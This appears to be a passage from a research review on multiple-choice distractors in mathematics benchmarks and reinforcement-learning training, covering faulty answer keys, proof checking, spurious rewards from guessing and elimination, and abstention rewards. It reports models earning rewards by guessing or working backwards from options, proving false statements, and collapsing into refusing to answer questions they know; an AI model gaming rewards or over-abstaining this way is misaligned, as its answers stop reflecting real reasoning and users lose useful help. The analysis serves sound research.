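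Other rules aim only to make wrong options look like the right answer. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, generated 120,000 arithmetic questions with wrong options that share the first digit, the last digit and usually the length of the right answer. Only some of the middle digits differ, and the program draws those at random. For 48213 × 87 = 4194531, the wrong options could be 4134231, 4194831 and 4164531. This design is meant to prevent a model from finding the right answer by checking only the last digit or the rough size of the result.

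Slightly better checks do identify the right answer in this example, without the full multiplication. The product must exceed 48000 × 87 = 4176000, which eliminates 4134231 and 4164531. Since 48213 is divisible by 9, the product must be too, which eliminates 4194831 because its digits add up to 30. This hardly affects the study, because its models answered immediately without writing out any reasoning. But a model trained by reinforcement learning can normally write out its reasoning, so it could discover such checks.

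These options also lack what made 232 a good distractor, because no particular mistake leads to 4134231. Their resemblance to the correct answer only stops a solver from rejecting them on sight.

### What goes wrong in construction

A distractor that is closer to the right answer is more likely to be correct itself. Guo and colleagues examined 35,000 rounds of automatic option writing for 5,000 medical questions. In 222 of the questions, the model at some point proposed an option equivalent to the correct one, usually under another name, such as thiamine for vitamin B1. Their pipeline checks for these options and replaces them. In mathematics, an equivalent pair would be 1/√2 and √2/2, which algebra software recognizes as equal, but equivalent statements in words are harder to detect with software.

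LiveMathematicianBench shows how hard it is to write false options for research mathematics, even with human review. In one example, the theorem contains the exponent c − o(1), where o(1) stands for any quantity that shrinks to zero. An option meant to be false has c + o(1) instead. By the usual convention, o(1) can be positive or negative, so the two expressions mean the same thing. The benchmark's answer is that something stronger than the listed options can be proven, but the full theorem is one of those options.

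Another example has two defensible answers. The question defines what it means for a group to be "superrigid in the strongest sense". One option states that certain groups are superrigid, and another that they are superrigid in the strongest sense. The benchmark accepts only the first option, although the question doesn't define "superrigid" on its own.

The knot question has a wrong answer key. A plain unknotted loop on a sphere needs no crossings, and its t and δ are both 0. The option marked correct requires at least 2(0 − 0) + 1 = 1 crossing, so it is false for this knot. All the other options fail too, except the "weaker" one, which requires at least 0. A model that tests this simplest case and picks the weaker option loses the point, and in training it would lose the reward.

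Distractors that strengthen a theorem carry a further risk, because the stronger claim may also be true. One question concerns a theorem that guarantees at least k/2 number fields of a certain kind, and a distractor raises this bound to (k + 1)/2. He and colleagues argue that the higher bound can't be achieved because the lower one comes from an explicit construction. But a construction that produces k/2 fields doesn't show that there are no more. When k is odd, the two bounds are equivalent, since the number of fields is a whole number. Distractors of this kind can also turn out to be correct later, if somebody proves the stronger result.

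Thirteen printed examples are too few to estimate how many of the 177 questions have such faults. But there is reason to expect some, because the pipeline keeps questions that a strong model got wrong, and a correct answer can be marked wrong when the answer key is faulty.

Telltale wording causes the opposite problem, because it lets a solver find the answer without solving the question. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) checks for it with 19 rules from education research, such as whether the grammar fits only one option. It also tests for giveaways by showing models the options without the question. In one example, a soda can is the only drink container in a list with styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A model could pick it as the odd one out, or it could infer that the question is probably about recycling. Inferring the question is closer to answering it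 properly, so *BenchMarker* counts only the cases where the model can't reconstruct the question.

Options written by language models often contain cues that give away the correct answer. *Enhancing Student Learning with LLM-Generated Retrieval Practice Questions* (2025) reports that about two thirds of the questions generated for data science courses were unusable. In some, the correct option was conspicuously long, and in others every option except the correct one contained a negation.

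Near-miss distractors can also give the answer away. In the knot question, each wrong option is one small edit away from the marked answer, and no other option is that close to all the rest. Someone who knows no knot theory could find the marked answer by picking the option most similar to the others. A prompt that requires every distractor to be close to the correct option, as LiveMathematicianBench's does, will tend to produce this pattern.

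Fixing one flaw can introduce another. MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge benchmark, added distractors written by a language model to make an older test harder. Accuracy fell, but Balepur and colleagues found that some of the new options were implausible and others were also correct answers. A lower score after such a change may therefore mean that the questions are harder or that some are now broken. Similarly, *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026) notes that removing a flaw changes the question, but showing that the scores have become more meaningful requires separate evidence. Automatic reviewers are of limited help. In *BenchMarker*'s main test, GPT-5 agreed with human judgments about writing flaws 81% of the time, while a reviewer that never reported a flaw would have agreed 74% of the time.

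### Misleading text inside the problem

A problem can also mislead a solver without offering wrong options, through misleading context, which is added text that encourages a wrong line of reasoning but does not change the correct answer. Suppose the divisibility question included the sentence "Recall that 6 × 15 = 90." The sentence is true and the answer is still 199, but the reminder may lead a solver to subtract the multiples of 90 and answer 221. Changing the range to 2000 would not count as misleading context, because it would change the correct answer.

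Misleading context, such as the reminder about 90, can cause an error that the solver would not otherwise have made. A distractor such as 221 mostly catches solvers who have already made the error, because they find their result among the options. However, a solver who makes an arithmetic slip and gets 198 will notice that no option matches and start again, a warning that an open-answer question doesn't give. Misleading context works in both formats, and in an open-answer question the model has little chance of guessing the correct answer.

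Like misleading context, the proof sketches in LiveMathematicianBench add text without changing the correct answer, but they are helpful. The hints that Zhang and colleagues add to their training problems are misleading context, and these problems need no answer options. A question can also contain both the reminder about 90 and the option 221. If a model then answers 221, finding out which one misled it requires separately testing the question without the reminder and without the option.

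## What must a model do to reject a plausible wrong answer?

A distractor such as 221 fools a solver who makes the error behind it, but some ways of answering a multiple-choice question never involve that error. A model can solve the problem first and then look for its result among the options. It can test each option and discard any that fails on an example or an extreme case. It can compare the options and work out which could be true together. Or it can guess from surface features, such as one option being longer than the rest.

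### Four ways to answer one question

Suppose a question asks for the strongest conclusion about n² − 1 = (n − 1)(n + 1) that holds for every odd integer n. Each option claims that n² − 1 is always divisible by a certain number.

| Option | Status | Reasoning that leads to it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | True but weaker | n − 1 and n + 1 are both even |
| 8 | Correct | Both are even, and one of them is also divisible by 4 |
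| 12 | False | Both are even, and one of n − 1, n and n + 1 is divisible by 3 (but it may be n) |
| 16 | False | Both are divisible by 4 (but only one is) |
| 24 | False | The correct reasoning for 8, plus the mistake about 3 |

A solver who works the problem first can write n as 2k + 1. Then n² − 1 = 4k(k + 1), and either k or k + 1 is even, so 8 always divides it. The solver also has to rule out a larger divisor, and checking n = 3 does that because n² − 1 is then exactly 8. A solver who stops after noticing that n − 1 and n + 1 are both even gets 4, which is one of the answer choices.

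Testing the options takes less work. Trying n = 1 gives 0, which every number on the list divides, so it eliminates nothing. But n = 3 gives 8, which eliminates 12, 16 and 24. No example can eliminate 4 or 8, since both divide the result for every odd n, so the solver picks 8 as the stronger answer. The solver gets the right answer without proving that 8 works for every odd number.

In LiveMathematicianBench's format, each question has one correct option, one weaker true option and three false ones, so a solver can sometimes rule out answers just by comparing the options. In this example, the options are 4, 8, 12, 16 and 24. Any number divisible by 24 is also divisible by 12, 8 and 4, so if 24 were correct, four options would be true. If 16 were correct, three would be true, and if 4 were correct, only one would be. That leaves 8 and 12, which improves the odds of a lucky guess from one in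 five to one in two without the solver having to think about n.

A model can even guess from surface features of the answer choices without reading the question, which is why some researchers test models with the question removed.

If the item showed no options, the model could still solve the problem as before, but it couldn't compare options or guess from their surface features. It could still test an answer, but it would have to propose one first. If it proposed 24, for example, trying n = 3 would reveal the mistake. It could also guess 8 from examples without proving it, since n = 3, 5, 7 and 9 give 8, 24, 48 and 80, and the largest number that divides all four is 8.

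These methods draw on different abilities. Solving the problem requires doing the mathematics, while testing an option requires checking a claim that the model did not derive. To choose between 4, 8 and 24, the model must detect when a statement is too weak or too strong. A model that has arrived at 24 must also be able to estimate that its result may be unreliable, or it will have no reason to test it. Researchers have measured each of these four abilities, though they overlap.

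### Doing the mathematics

A right answer is weak evidence of sound reasoning if a model can guess it. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) compares short answers with full proofs at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a competition for school students. Its test suite, IMO-Bench, contains 400 short-answer problems, altered so that models could not simply recall the originals, and 60 proof problems, divided into a basic and an advanced set. Experts graded the proofs from 0 to 7. The table shows the percentage of short answers that were right and the percentage of available points that the proofs earned.

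| Model | Short answers | Basic proofs | Advanced proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.6 | 59.0 | 20.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.2 | 55.2 | 17.6 |
| Grok 4 | 73.1 | 46.7 | 18.6 |
| Gemini Deep Think (IMO Gold) | 80.0 | 89.0 | 65.7 |

Luong and colleagues conclude that most models' right short answers don't necessarily reflect correct reasoning. But the two tasks use different problems, so comparing them can't show how many of Grok 4's right answers rested on bad arguments. Difficulty doesn't seem to explain the gap. The advanced set is five complete IMO-style exams, so a third of its problems are at the hardest level, compared with 29% of the short-answer problems. Familiarity might explain some of it, because 18 of the 30 advanced problems are entirely new, while the short-answer problems are altered versions of old ones.

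Newer models write much better proofs. *Beyond Benchmarks* lists two proof-based competitions, Putnam 2025 and USAMO 2026, among the tests MathArena has retired. More advanced mathematics is still harder for them. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collects 245 proof problems from university exams, textbooks and a student contest. GPT-5.5, the best model in its July test, scored 64.5% on the undergraduate problems and 48.9% on those at doctoral qualifying exam level. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reports that the best model in the second round of First Proof got six or seven of ten research-level questions basically right.

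### Checking someone else's claim

The second part of *AdvancedMathBench* tests whether models can check proofs that other models wrote. Experts labelled 888 such proofs as valid or invalid and identified the errors. The tested model receives the problem and the proof, gives a verdict and explains it. Another model, given the experts' notes, judges whether the explanation is right. This second model agreed with human judges 96.7% of the time.

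The summary score, balanced F1, is the harmonic mean of the percentage of valid proofs the model accepts and the percentage of invalid proofs it rejects. It stays close to the lower of the two, so a model that accepts everything scores zero. In the table's first and third columns, a verdict counts only if the explanation is also right.

| Model | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected, for any reason | Invalid proofs rejected for the right reason | Balanced F1 |
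|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1 | 70.6 | 55.8 | 65.1 |
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 78.9 | 73.3 | 55.1 | 64.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0 | 49.0 | 39.1 | 55.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.8 | 37.9 | 35.0 | 51.0 |

Most of the models accepted wrong proofs too readily, and even the best one properly rejected only 56% of them. GPT-5.5 was stricter than Claude Opus 4.8, but a quarter of its correct rejections came with a wrong or incomplete explanation. On multiple-choice questions, a model can likewise eliminate a distractor for a bad reason and still get the full reward. Kong and colleagues kept the proofs on which repeated automatic checks disagreed. These were harder to judge than usual, so the rates don't describe everyday proof checking.

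Checking is also hard when the task is to assign a grade. Luong and colleagues gave models 1,000 expert-graded solutions to olympiad problems and had them predict which of four grades each solution had received. The best model, o3, was right 54.0% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing.

A model can also make an error it can recognize. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, had models write and check proofs in a simple formal language that a program can verify. Models often wrote an invalid step in a proof and then rejected the same step when they saw it on its own. Even the strongest models did this. This suggests that a model may make an error while solving a multiple-choice question and still be able to reject it when testing the options one by one.

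Training improves checking, at least when the reward targets it. Kong and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model with GRPO to judge proofs and tested it on 94 held-out ones. When the reward depended only on the verdict, the share of invalid proofs it rejected rose from 51.6% to 67.3%, but the share of valid proofs it accepted fell from 76.1% to 65.5%, so much of what it learned was to be stricter. Rewarding good explanations as well raised the rejection rate to 72.1% without lowering acceptance any further. With more training data, including corrected versions of flawed proofs, and a rule that eight separate checks must all accept a proof, the system rejected 85.0% of invalid proofs and accepted 79.4% of valid ones. The training proofs came from the benchmark's own problems, so these results show transfer to new proofs but not necessarily to new problems.

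### Noticing that a statement is too strong or too weak

In *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) tested whether models detect that a theorem is false. They used a language model to turn competition problems from 2025 into plausible false statements, which an olympiad medallist checked and refined. One original problem is to find all functions f on very large integers that satisfy f(xy + c) = f(x) + f(y). The only solution is the function that is always zero. The altered problem is to show that a nonzero solution exists.

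Across the 501 altered problems, GPT-5 did best of eleven models but still offered a proof of the false statement 28.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for DeepSeek-V3.1. Being able to do the mathematics helped a lot. On the proof problems, GPT-5 accepted 20.8% of the false statements when it could solve the original problem and 47.2% when it couldn't.

Some of these failures occur because the model doesn't check whether the statement is true. When Petrov and colleagues told DeepSeek-V3.1 to verify the statement before proving it, its failure rate fell by 34 percentage points. A request for a proof implies that the statement is true, whereas a multiple-choice question implies that most of its options are wrong. A model may therefore be better at rejecting a false statement when it appears as an option than when it appears in a request for a proof.

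In *Soohak*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave models 99 questions with no proper answer. The benchmark's reviewers had rejected these submissions for contradicting themselves, lacking an assumption or having more than one answer. A model gets credit only if it identifies the flaw. A model that repairs the question without saying so and answers what the writer probably meant gets no credit, so the scores may understate how many flaws models notice.

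GLM-5 scored highest, at 49.5%, followed by GPT-OSS-120B at 43.8%. GPT-5 scored 43.1%, Claude Opus 4.5 26.6% and Qwen3-235B 2.7%. The order was quite different on the benchmark's 340 hard problems that do have answers, where Gemini 3 Pro came first with 30.4% and GLM-5 solved only 9.6%.

More computation also helped with solving problems but not with spotting flaws. Son and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-120B more reasoning effort and a longer limit. The share of hard problems it solved at least once in three attempts rose from 18.5% to 29.7%, but the share of flawed questions it caught fell from 60.6% to 55.6%. That fall is only five questions and may be due to chance, but there is no sign that spotting flaws improved as solving did.

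Neither benchmark includes statements that are true but weaker than they could be, like the option 4. The closest evidence comes from the substitution-resistant questions in LiveMathematicianBench, where a solver has to see that something stronger than a true option holds. Models do badly on these questions, but the questions have faults that make it hard to tell how many of the errors come from failing to notice that a true option is too weak.

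### Knowing when a result is unreliable

A model that could detect when its answer was doubtful could check that answer. Yax and colleagues trained ten small open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, how likely they were to get it right. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic. Before training, the estimates the models gave when asked directly were almost unrelated to their accuracy, with a correlation of 0.04. After training, a small added component read the estimates from the models' internal activity, and the correlation was 0.73. This change in method probably accounts for some of the improvement.

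The trained estimates followed two different things. On questions similar to the training questions, they followed accuracy. On less familiar questions, they followed consistency, which measures how strongly the model favours one option, right or wrong:

consistency = 1 − (entropy of the model's probabilities for the options ÷ the largest possible entropy)

Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are. It is zero if the model puts all the probability on one option, and greatest if it spreads it evenly. Suppose a model gives a distractor a probability of 94% and each of the other three options 2%. Its accuracy on the question is 0.02, but its consistency is about 0.79. A confidence estimate that follows consistency would be high, although the model is almost certain to be wrong.

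This is a serious limitation for resisting distractors, because a very strong distractor produces this pattern. Models trained on arithmetic predicted their accuracy on other arithmetic questions, but on science and medicine their predictions followed how consistent their answers were. So training could teach a model that it tends to get a certain kind of problem wrong without teaching it to recognize confident errors elsewhere. These models did not reason at length, and one that did might notice a contradiction along the way. Yax and colleagues leave reasoning tasks and larger models to future work.

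### One skill or several?

If resisting distractors were a single skill, models good at one of these tasks should be good at the others, and training on one should improve the rest. Kong and colleagues compared proving with checking on 31 doctoral-level problems, across eleven models and settings. Proving had a rank correlation of only 0.21 with balanced F1, but 0.78 with rejecting invalid proofs and −0.49 with accepting valid ones. Models that write better proofs catch more errors. They also seem more inclined to reject valid proofs, but with eleven data points, only the 0.78 correlation is clearly more than chance.

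This fits the results of Petrov and colleagues, where models that solved more of the original problems tended to accept fewer false statements (a correlation of −0.68). The main exception is in *Soohak*, where the model that spotted the most flawed questions was one of the weakest at solving hard problems. Mathematical ability seems to help models reject false claims, but it doesn't explain their tendency to object or how well they can judge their own limits.

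In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of training, which correlations between models don't show. Using GRPO, they trained one copy of each of three Qwen2.5 models to solve problems and another only to judge whether its own answers were right. The table shows the percentage of problems solved, averaged over six benchmarks, and the percentage of another model's solutions judged correctly.

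| Model | Solving, after training to solve | Solving, after training to judge | Judging, before training | Judging, after training to solve | Judging, after training to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 20.2 | 21.7 | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 |
| 3B | 28.5 | 29.5 | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 |
| 7B | 38.9 | 38.4 | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 |

Models trained to judge answers solved problems about as well as models trained to solve them. Training to solve barely changed judging in the smallest model, made it worse in the middle one and improved it in the largest. Chen and colleagues see this as an asymmetry between the two abilities.

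A simpler explanation for the transfer from judging to solving is that training to judge may also be practice at solving, since the surest way to judge an answer is to solve the problem and compare. The gains were also small where a comparison with the untrained model is available, so the two kinds of training could look equally good for solving because neither helps much. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the 1.5B model's majority answer was right 52.2% of the time before training, 54.2% after training to solve and 55.2% after training to judge.

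Even training aimed at one of these abilities may not improve it much. Petrov and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on its own good responses, 90% of them chosen to teach it to reject false statements. Its failure rate on *BrokenMath* fell only from 55.5% to 50.9%, a drop about as large as the margin of error on the first figure. Reinforcement learning might work better than this supervised training.

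The evidence suggests that rejecting a plausible wrong answer takes several skills rather than one, and that mathematical ability contributes to most of them. If so, training on questions with distractors should mainly improve whatever earns the reward. In the question about n² − 1, a model can earn it by trying n = 3 and choosing the stronger of the two remaining options. That habit would help on an open-answer question only if the model also tested its own answers. If a single skill were involved, training should help on open-answer questions even if the model didn't do this, and it should improve proof checking too.

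On the several-skills view, multiple-choice training is also limited because it rewards a model only for ranking the right option above the others. A model that rates all five options highly is not penalized as long as it rates the right one highest. Its score could therefore rise while it remained just as likely to accept a wrong proof shown on its own, or to keep its own answer of 24 when 8 is not listed as an alternative.

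## How do guessing and elimination distort the reward?

On a multiple-choice item, a rollout can earn the reward without a sound argument. For the question about n² − 1, a rollout might make an algebra error, arrive at 10, and then choose 8 because 10 isn't an option and 8 is close. Training then reinforces the error along with everything else in the rollout.

### Sound and spurious rewards

Guo and colleagues split the probability of a reward into two parts:

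P(reward) = P(sound) × P(right option, given sound) + P(flawed) × P(right option, given flawed)

"Sound" and "flawed" refer to the reasoning, and the second product is the probability of a spurious reward. The chance of choosing the right option after sound reasoning is normally close to 1, because the model then fails only through a slip such as writing the wrong letter. But the answer key is wrong for the knot question in LiveMathematicianBench, so sound reasoning is never rewarded there and every reward is spurious.

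Guo and colleagues then model the chance of being right despite flawed reasoning:

P(right option, given flawed) = (1 − λ)s + λ/n

- n is the number of options.
- λ (lambda) is the weight of random guessing, from 0 to 1. At λ = 1, every flawed attempt ends in a blind guess.
- s is the chance that a flawed attempt ends on the right option when the model doesn't guess blindly. Weak distractors raise s, because the model can dismiss them without knowing the answer. Strong distractors lower it, because flawed reasoning leads to them.

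Adding options reduces only the guessing term, λ/n. If the extra options are easy to dismiss, s stays high and elimination works as well as before.

### A case with five options

Suppose a model solves a five-option question in 10% of its attempts and guesses blindly in the rest. It earns a reward in 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 28% of attempts. Lucky guesses account for 18 of those 28 percentage points, so about 64% of the rewards are spurious.

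If strong distractors attract so many of the flawed attempts that only 5% of flawed attempts reach the right option (as with s = 0 and λ = 0.25 in the formula), the model earns a reward in 14.5% of all attempts, and the spurious share falls to 31%. With weak distractors, the model might immediately rule out three wrong options and guess between the remaining two, so 50% of flawed attempts would reach the right option. The table also includes the open-answer version of the question, assuming that flawed reasoning never produces the right answer there.

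| Case | Flawed attempts that hit | Attempts that earn a reward | Spurious share of rewards | Groups of 8 with a signal | Groups with a signal but no sound attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open answer | 0% | 10% | 0% | 57% | 0% |
| Strong distractors | 5% | 14.5% | 31% | 71% | 14% |
| Blind guessing | 20% | 28% | 64% | 93% | 36% |
| Elimination down to two | 50% | 55% | 82% | 99% | 43% |

Even with a spurious share of 64%, training moves the model from guessing towards solving over enough rollouts. In a large group with 28% right answers, solved attempts and lucky guesses both get an advantage of +1.60. But four in five guesses are wrong and get −0.62, so guesses average −0.18. The lucky guesses make the shift towards solving slower and less reliable.

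Elimination is a bigger problem because it is rewarded consistently. Suppose a model gets a question right 40% of the time when it tries to derive the answer, and 50% of the time when it narrows the list to two and guesses. Training will favour elimination, even though the model could have learned to solve the question. On the open-answer version, elimination gets no reward, so training favours derivation.

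### When every attempt is a guess

If the model can't solve the question at all, the open-answer version produces no update because all its answers are wrong. If the question has five options and the model guesses blindly, 83% of groups of eight answers (1 − 0.2⁸ − 0.8⁸) contain both right and wrong ones, so GRPO changes the weights.

These changes are noise with respect to mathematical skill, because the arguments in the lucky rollouts are no better than those in the unlucky ones. The update still makes every word in the lucky rollouts more likely, but over many groups these random effects tend to cancel. The lucky rollouts for a question share only the option they chose, so the model learns to choose that option on that question and thereby memorizes the answer key.

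Selecting training items by pass rate doesn't filter out guessing, because random guessing on a five-option item gives a pass rate of about 20%, which could also come from a hard but learnable problem. The pass rate therefore has to be compared with 1/n, where n is the number of options, before it can be used to judge difficulty.

### How often models get spurious rewards

Guo and colleagues measured how often Qwen2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B earned a spurious reward by reaching the right answer through incorrect reasoning. A larger model, DeepSeek-V3.1, judged the answer and reasoning in each sampled response, and people verified its judgments. On MMLU-Pro, 24.1% of responses earned a spurious reward when the questions had two options, compared with 9.5% when they had ten. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the rate was 26.0% with weak distractors and 11.0% with stronger ones. The samples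 were small (400 pairs of responses for MMLU-Pro and 200 for MedQA), but drops of about 15 points are too large to be due to chance.

The drop on MMLU-Pro is smaller than it would be if all spurious rewards came from blind guessing. In that case, going from two options to ten would cut the rate to a fifth, from 24.1% to about 5%. If we fit the formula to both rates and assume that only n changes, about 18 of the original 24 points came from blind guessing and 6 from the systematic preference s. With ten options, guessing contributes fewer than 4 points, while s still contributes 6. This estimate is rough, since extra distractors probably lower s as well. But it suggests that most of the spurious rewards left at ten options don't come from blind guessing, and that adding more options would do little to reduce them.

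### Why a penalty for wrong answers changes nothing

Some exams deter guessing by subtracting points for wrong answers. Under GRPO, a fixed penalty has no effect, because subtracting the mean cancels any shift in the rewards and dividing by the standard deviation cancels any change of scale. In a group with two right and six wrong answers, rewards of 1 and 0 give advantages of +1.73 and −0.58. With rewards of 1 and −1, the mean is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.866, so the advantages are still 1.5 ÷ 0.866 = +1.73 and −0.5 ÷ 0.866 = −0.58. A penalty of 10 also gives the same advantages.

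Guo and colleagues used a variant, RLOO, that compares each rollout's reward with the average reward of the other rollouts and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. With RLOO, a penalty makes every update larger but doesn't change which rollouts training encourages.

Penalties work in exams because students can leave a question blank. A model that always has to answer can't do better than guess when it doesn't know. Suppose it can also answer "I don't know" for a reward of 0, while a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one costs k. If the model has a probability q of being right, answering earns q − k(1 − q) on average, which is more than 0 only when

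q > k/(1 + k)

With five options, a blind guess is correct with probability q = 0.2, so abstaining is better than guessing if the penalty for a wrong answer is above 1/4. If the model first eliminates three wrong options, q rises to 0.5, and the penalty must exceed 1 for abstaining to be better.

Normalization can't cancel this, since there are now three different rewards. With k = 1, in a group of one solved attempt, one lucky guess, four wrong guesses and two abstentions, the right answers get +1.51, the abstentions +0.30 and the wrong answers −0.90. The lucky guess still earns as much as the solved attempt, but the five guesses average −0.42, which is less than the reward for abstaining.

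### What happens when models can abstain

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared two rewards on factual questions with open answers. Both gave 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The two-level reward also gave −1 for abstaining, while the three-level reward gave 0. They trained Llama-3.1-8B with GRPO and gave it retrieved documents. Before this training, the model answered an average of 37.7% of questions correctly and 54.1% wrongly across four benchmarks. With the two-level reward, it answered 52.2% correctly and 47.7% wrongly, so it almost never abstained. With the three-level reward, it answered 44.4% correctly and only 18.8% wrongly. Compared with the two-level reward, abstention removed most of the wrong answers but lowered accuracy by about eight points.

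*Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) added "I don't know" as a fifth option to four-option medical exam questions. It gave a reward of 1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones, and varied the reward for abstaining. The table shows the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions after GRPO training. The second column, calculated from the rewards, gives the confidence above which answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining.

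| Reward for abstaining | Confidence needed | Qwen-3-4B: right / wrong / abstained | Granite-3.3-2B: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 |
| 0 | 50% | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 | 0 / 0 / 100 |

When abstaining earns −0.5, the same as a blind guess among four options, neither model abstained. When it earns 0.3, Qwen's right and wrong answers each fell by about 17 points compared with the untrained model, which could also abstain. That is much better than abstaining at random, which would have removed more than two right answers for every wrong one. Granite stopped answering. The test set had about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

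The same method did worse on open-answer mathematics. On MATH, the untrained Granite model abstained on 0.03% of problems, so its rollouts contained almost no abstentions to reward. After reinforcement learning, it answered 66% correctly and 34% wrongly and never abstained. Jha and colleagues then taught it to abstain with supervised examples first. It abstained on 39%, answered 35% correctly and got 26% wrong. They point out that this halves the untrained model's errors. But the model was right in only 57% of the answers it did give, compared with 66% without the supervised step, so the abstentions hadn't made its answers more reliable. (The two runs also used different rewards for abstaining.)

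Granite's refusal to answer any medical question is an example of a wider problem, which *KARL* (2026) traces to groups that contain only wrong answers and abstentions. In these groups, abstaining always has a positive advantage, and normalization makes that advantage the same size no matter how much more abstaining earns than a wrong answer. Hard benchmarks produce many such groups because right answers are rare. Training then teaches the model to stop trying, so it no longer produces the occasional right answers it needed to learn from.

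Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action*, found that abstaining can spread to questions the model knows. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard trivia questions where answering everything lost points on average. On 500 held-out questions that the model was good at, its median probability of answering fell from 100% to below 1% within ten training steps. When they forced it to answer, it was still right at least 94% of the time. In a control run, they removed the reward signal from only the hard questions, and the model kept answering the easy ones. They suggest that methods like TruthRL avoid this collapse because answering everything doesn't lose points on the data those methods train on. With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, answering everything loses points whenever the average pass rate is below 50%, as it would be on most hard benchmarks.

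Che and colleagues also proved that GRPO can cancel the effect of the penalty. If a group has seven abstentions and one answer, that answer gets +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, regardless of the penalty's size. A penalty of 4.5 should teach the model to answer only when it is at least 82% sure, but when answers are this rare, the threshold drops to 50%.

Some methods compute advantages differently. UCPO, described in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026), updates only from groups that contain both right and wrong answers. This excludes the groups that *KARL* identifies as the cause of the problem.

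Che and colleagues' own solution is to make the model answer every question in training and report its confidence, c. The reward is 2 for a right answer, plus 1 − (Y − c)², where Y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second part is highest on average when c equals the probability that the answer is right. Users can then ignore answers whose confidence is below a threshold they choose. After training, the 1.5B model was confident enough to answer about 80% of questions, up from 47%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%.

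On multiple-choice items, this reward could distinguish solved answers from lucky guesses. A solved answer with c = 1 earns 3, while a lucky guess with an honest c = 0.2 earns 2.36. But this works only if the model estimates its confidence in each attempt separately. In the experiments, a small added component estimated confidence from the question alone, so a solution and a lucky guess at the same question would get the same c.

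### Should trainers remove the options?

A more drastic remedy is to delete the options and make the model produce the answer. Guo and colleagues report that multiple-choice questions were either converted this way or discarded for Kimi k1.5 and Seed-Thinking-v1.5, two Chinese reasoning models. Nemotron-CrossThink, an NVIDIA project, converted only questions that make sense without their options, which excludes any that begin "Which of the following". Med-RLVR kept the options in medical training and found that the model learned to skip the reasoning and answer directly.

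Big-Math is the largest effort to convert multiple-choice mathematics questions into open ones. Albalak, Phung and colleagues (2025) argue in *BIG-MATH* that guessable formats reward incorrect reasoning, so they removed multiple-choice, true/false and yes/no questions from their collection. They found over 117,000 multiple-choice questions and tried to convert them with Llama-3.1-405B. The model extracted the key information from each question, rewrote it as an open question, judged whether the rewriting had lost or added anything, and ran a final check, which left 88,983 open questions. They then dropped questions that neither of two Llama models could solve, because the new answer might be wrong, and questions that the smaller model always solved. After further filtering, 47,010 remained, about 40% of the original number. Some of the questions dropped as unsolved were probably sound but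 hard, and such questions are needed to train a stronger model.

The best evidence for converting multiple-choice questions to open ones comes from *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026), which removed the options from mathematics and engineering questions in SuperGPQA, a graduate-level benchmark. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 fell from 69.1% to 57.2%, and that of Qwen3-235B from 69.3% to 53.7%. Open questions are harder, so the drop alone doesn't prove that the models relied on shortcuts. But in one example, Qwen3-235B worked backwards from the options to the right answer, and without them it made false assumptions and got the question wrong.

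They also generated three training sets on the same topics. The answers were formulas and other mathematical objects in one set, numbers in another and option letters in the third. They trained a copy of Qwen3-4B-Base on each set with GRPO. The table shows the scores in percent. PrincipiaBench and AIME have open answers, while SuperGPQA and GPQA-Diamond, a science benchmark, are multiple-choice here.

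| Training answers | PrincipiaBench | AIME 2025 | SuperGPQA | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 11.3 | 10.2 | 20.5 | 18.1 |
| Mathematical objects | 29.7 | 24.0 | 45.5 | 43.6 |
| Numbers | 27.3 | 23.8 | 46.1 | 43.5 |
| Option letters | 25.0 | 19.8 | 34.7 | 29.3 |

The model trained on options did worst on every test, even the multiple-choice ones. Aggarwal and colleagues suspect that training reinforced working backwards from the options, and conclude that multiple-choice training gives "little transferable signal". That seems too strong, because this model's score on PrincipiaBench still more than doubled. The experiment also compared answer formats, not wrong options of different strength, so stronger wrong options might have closed the gap.

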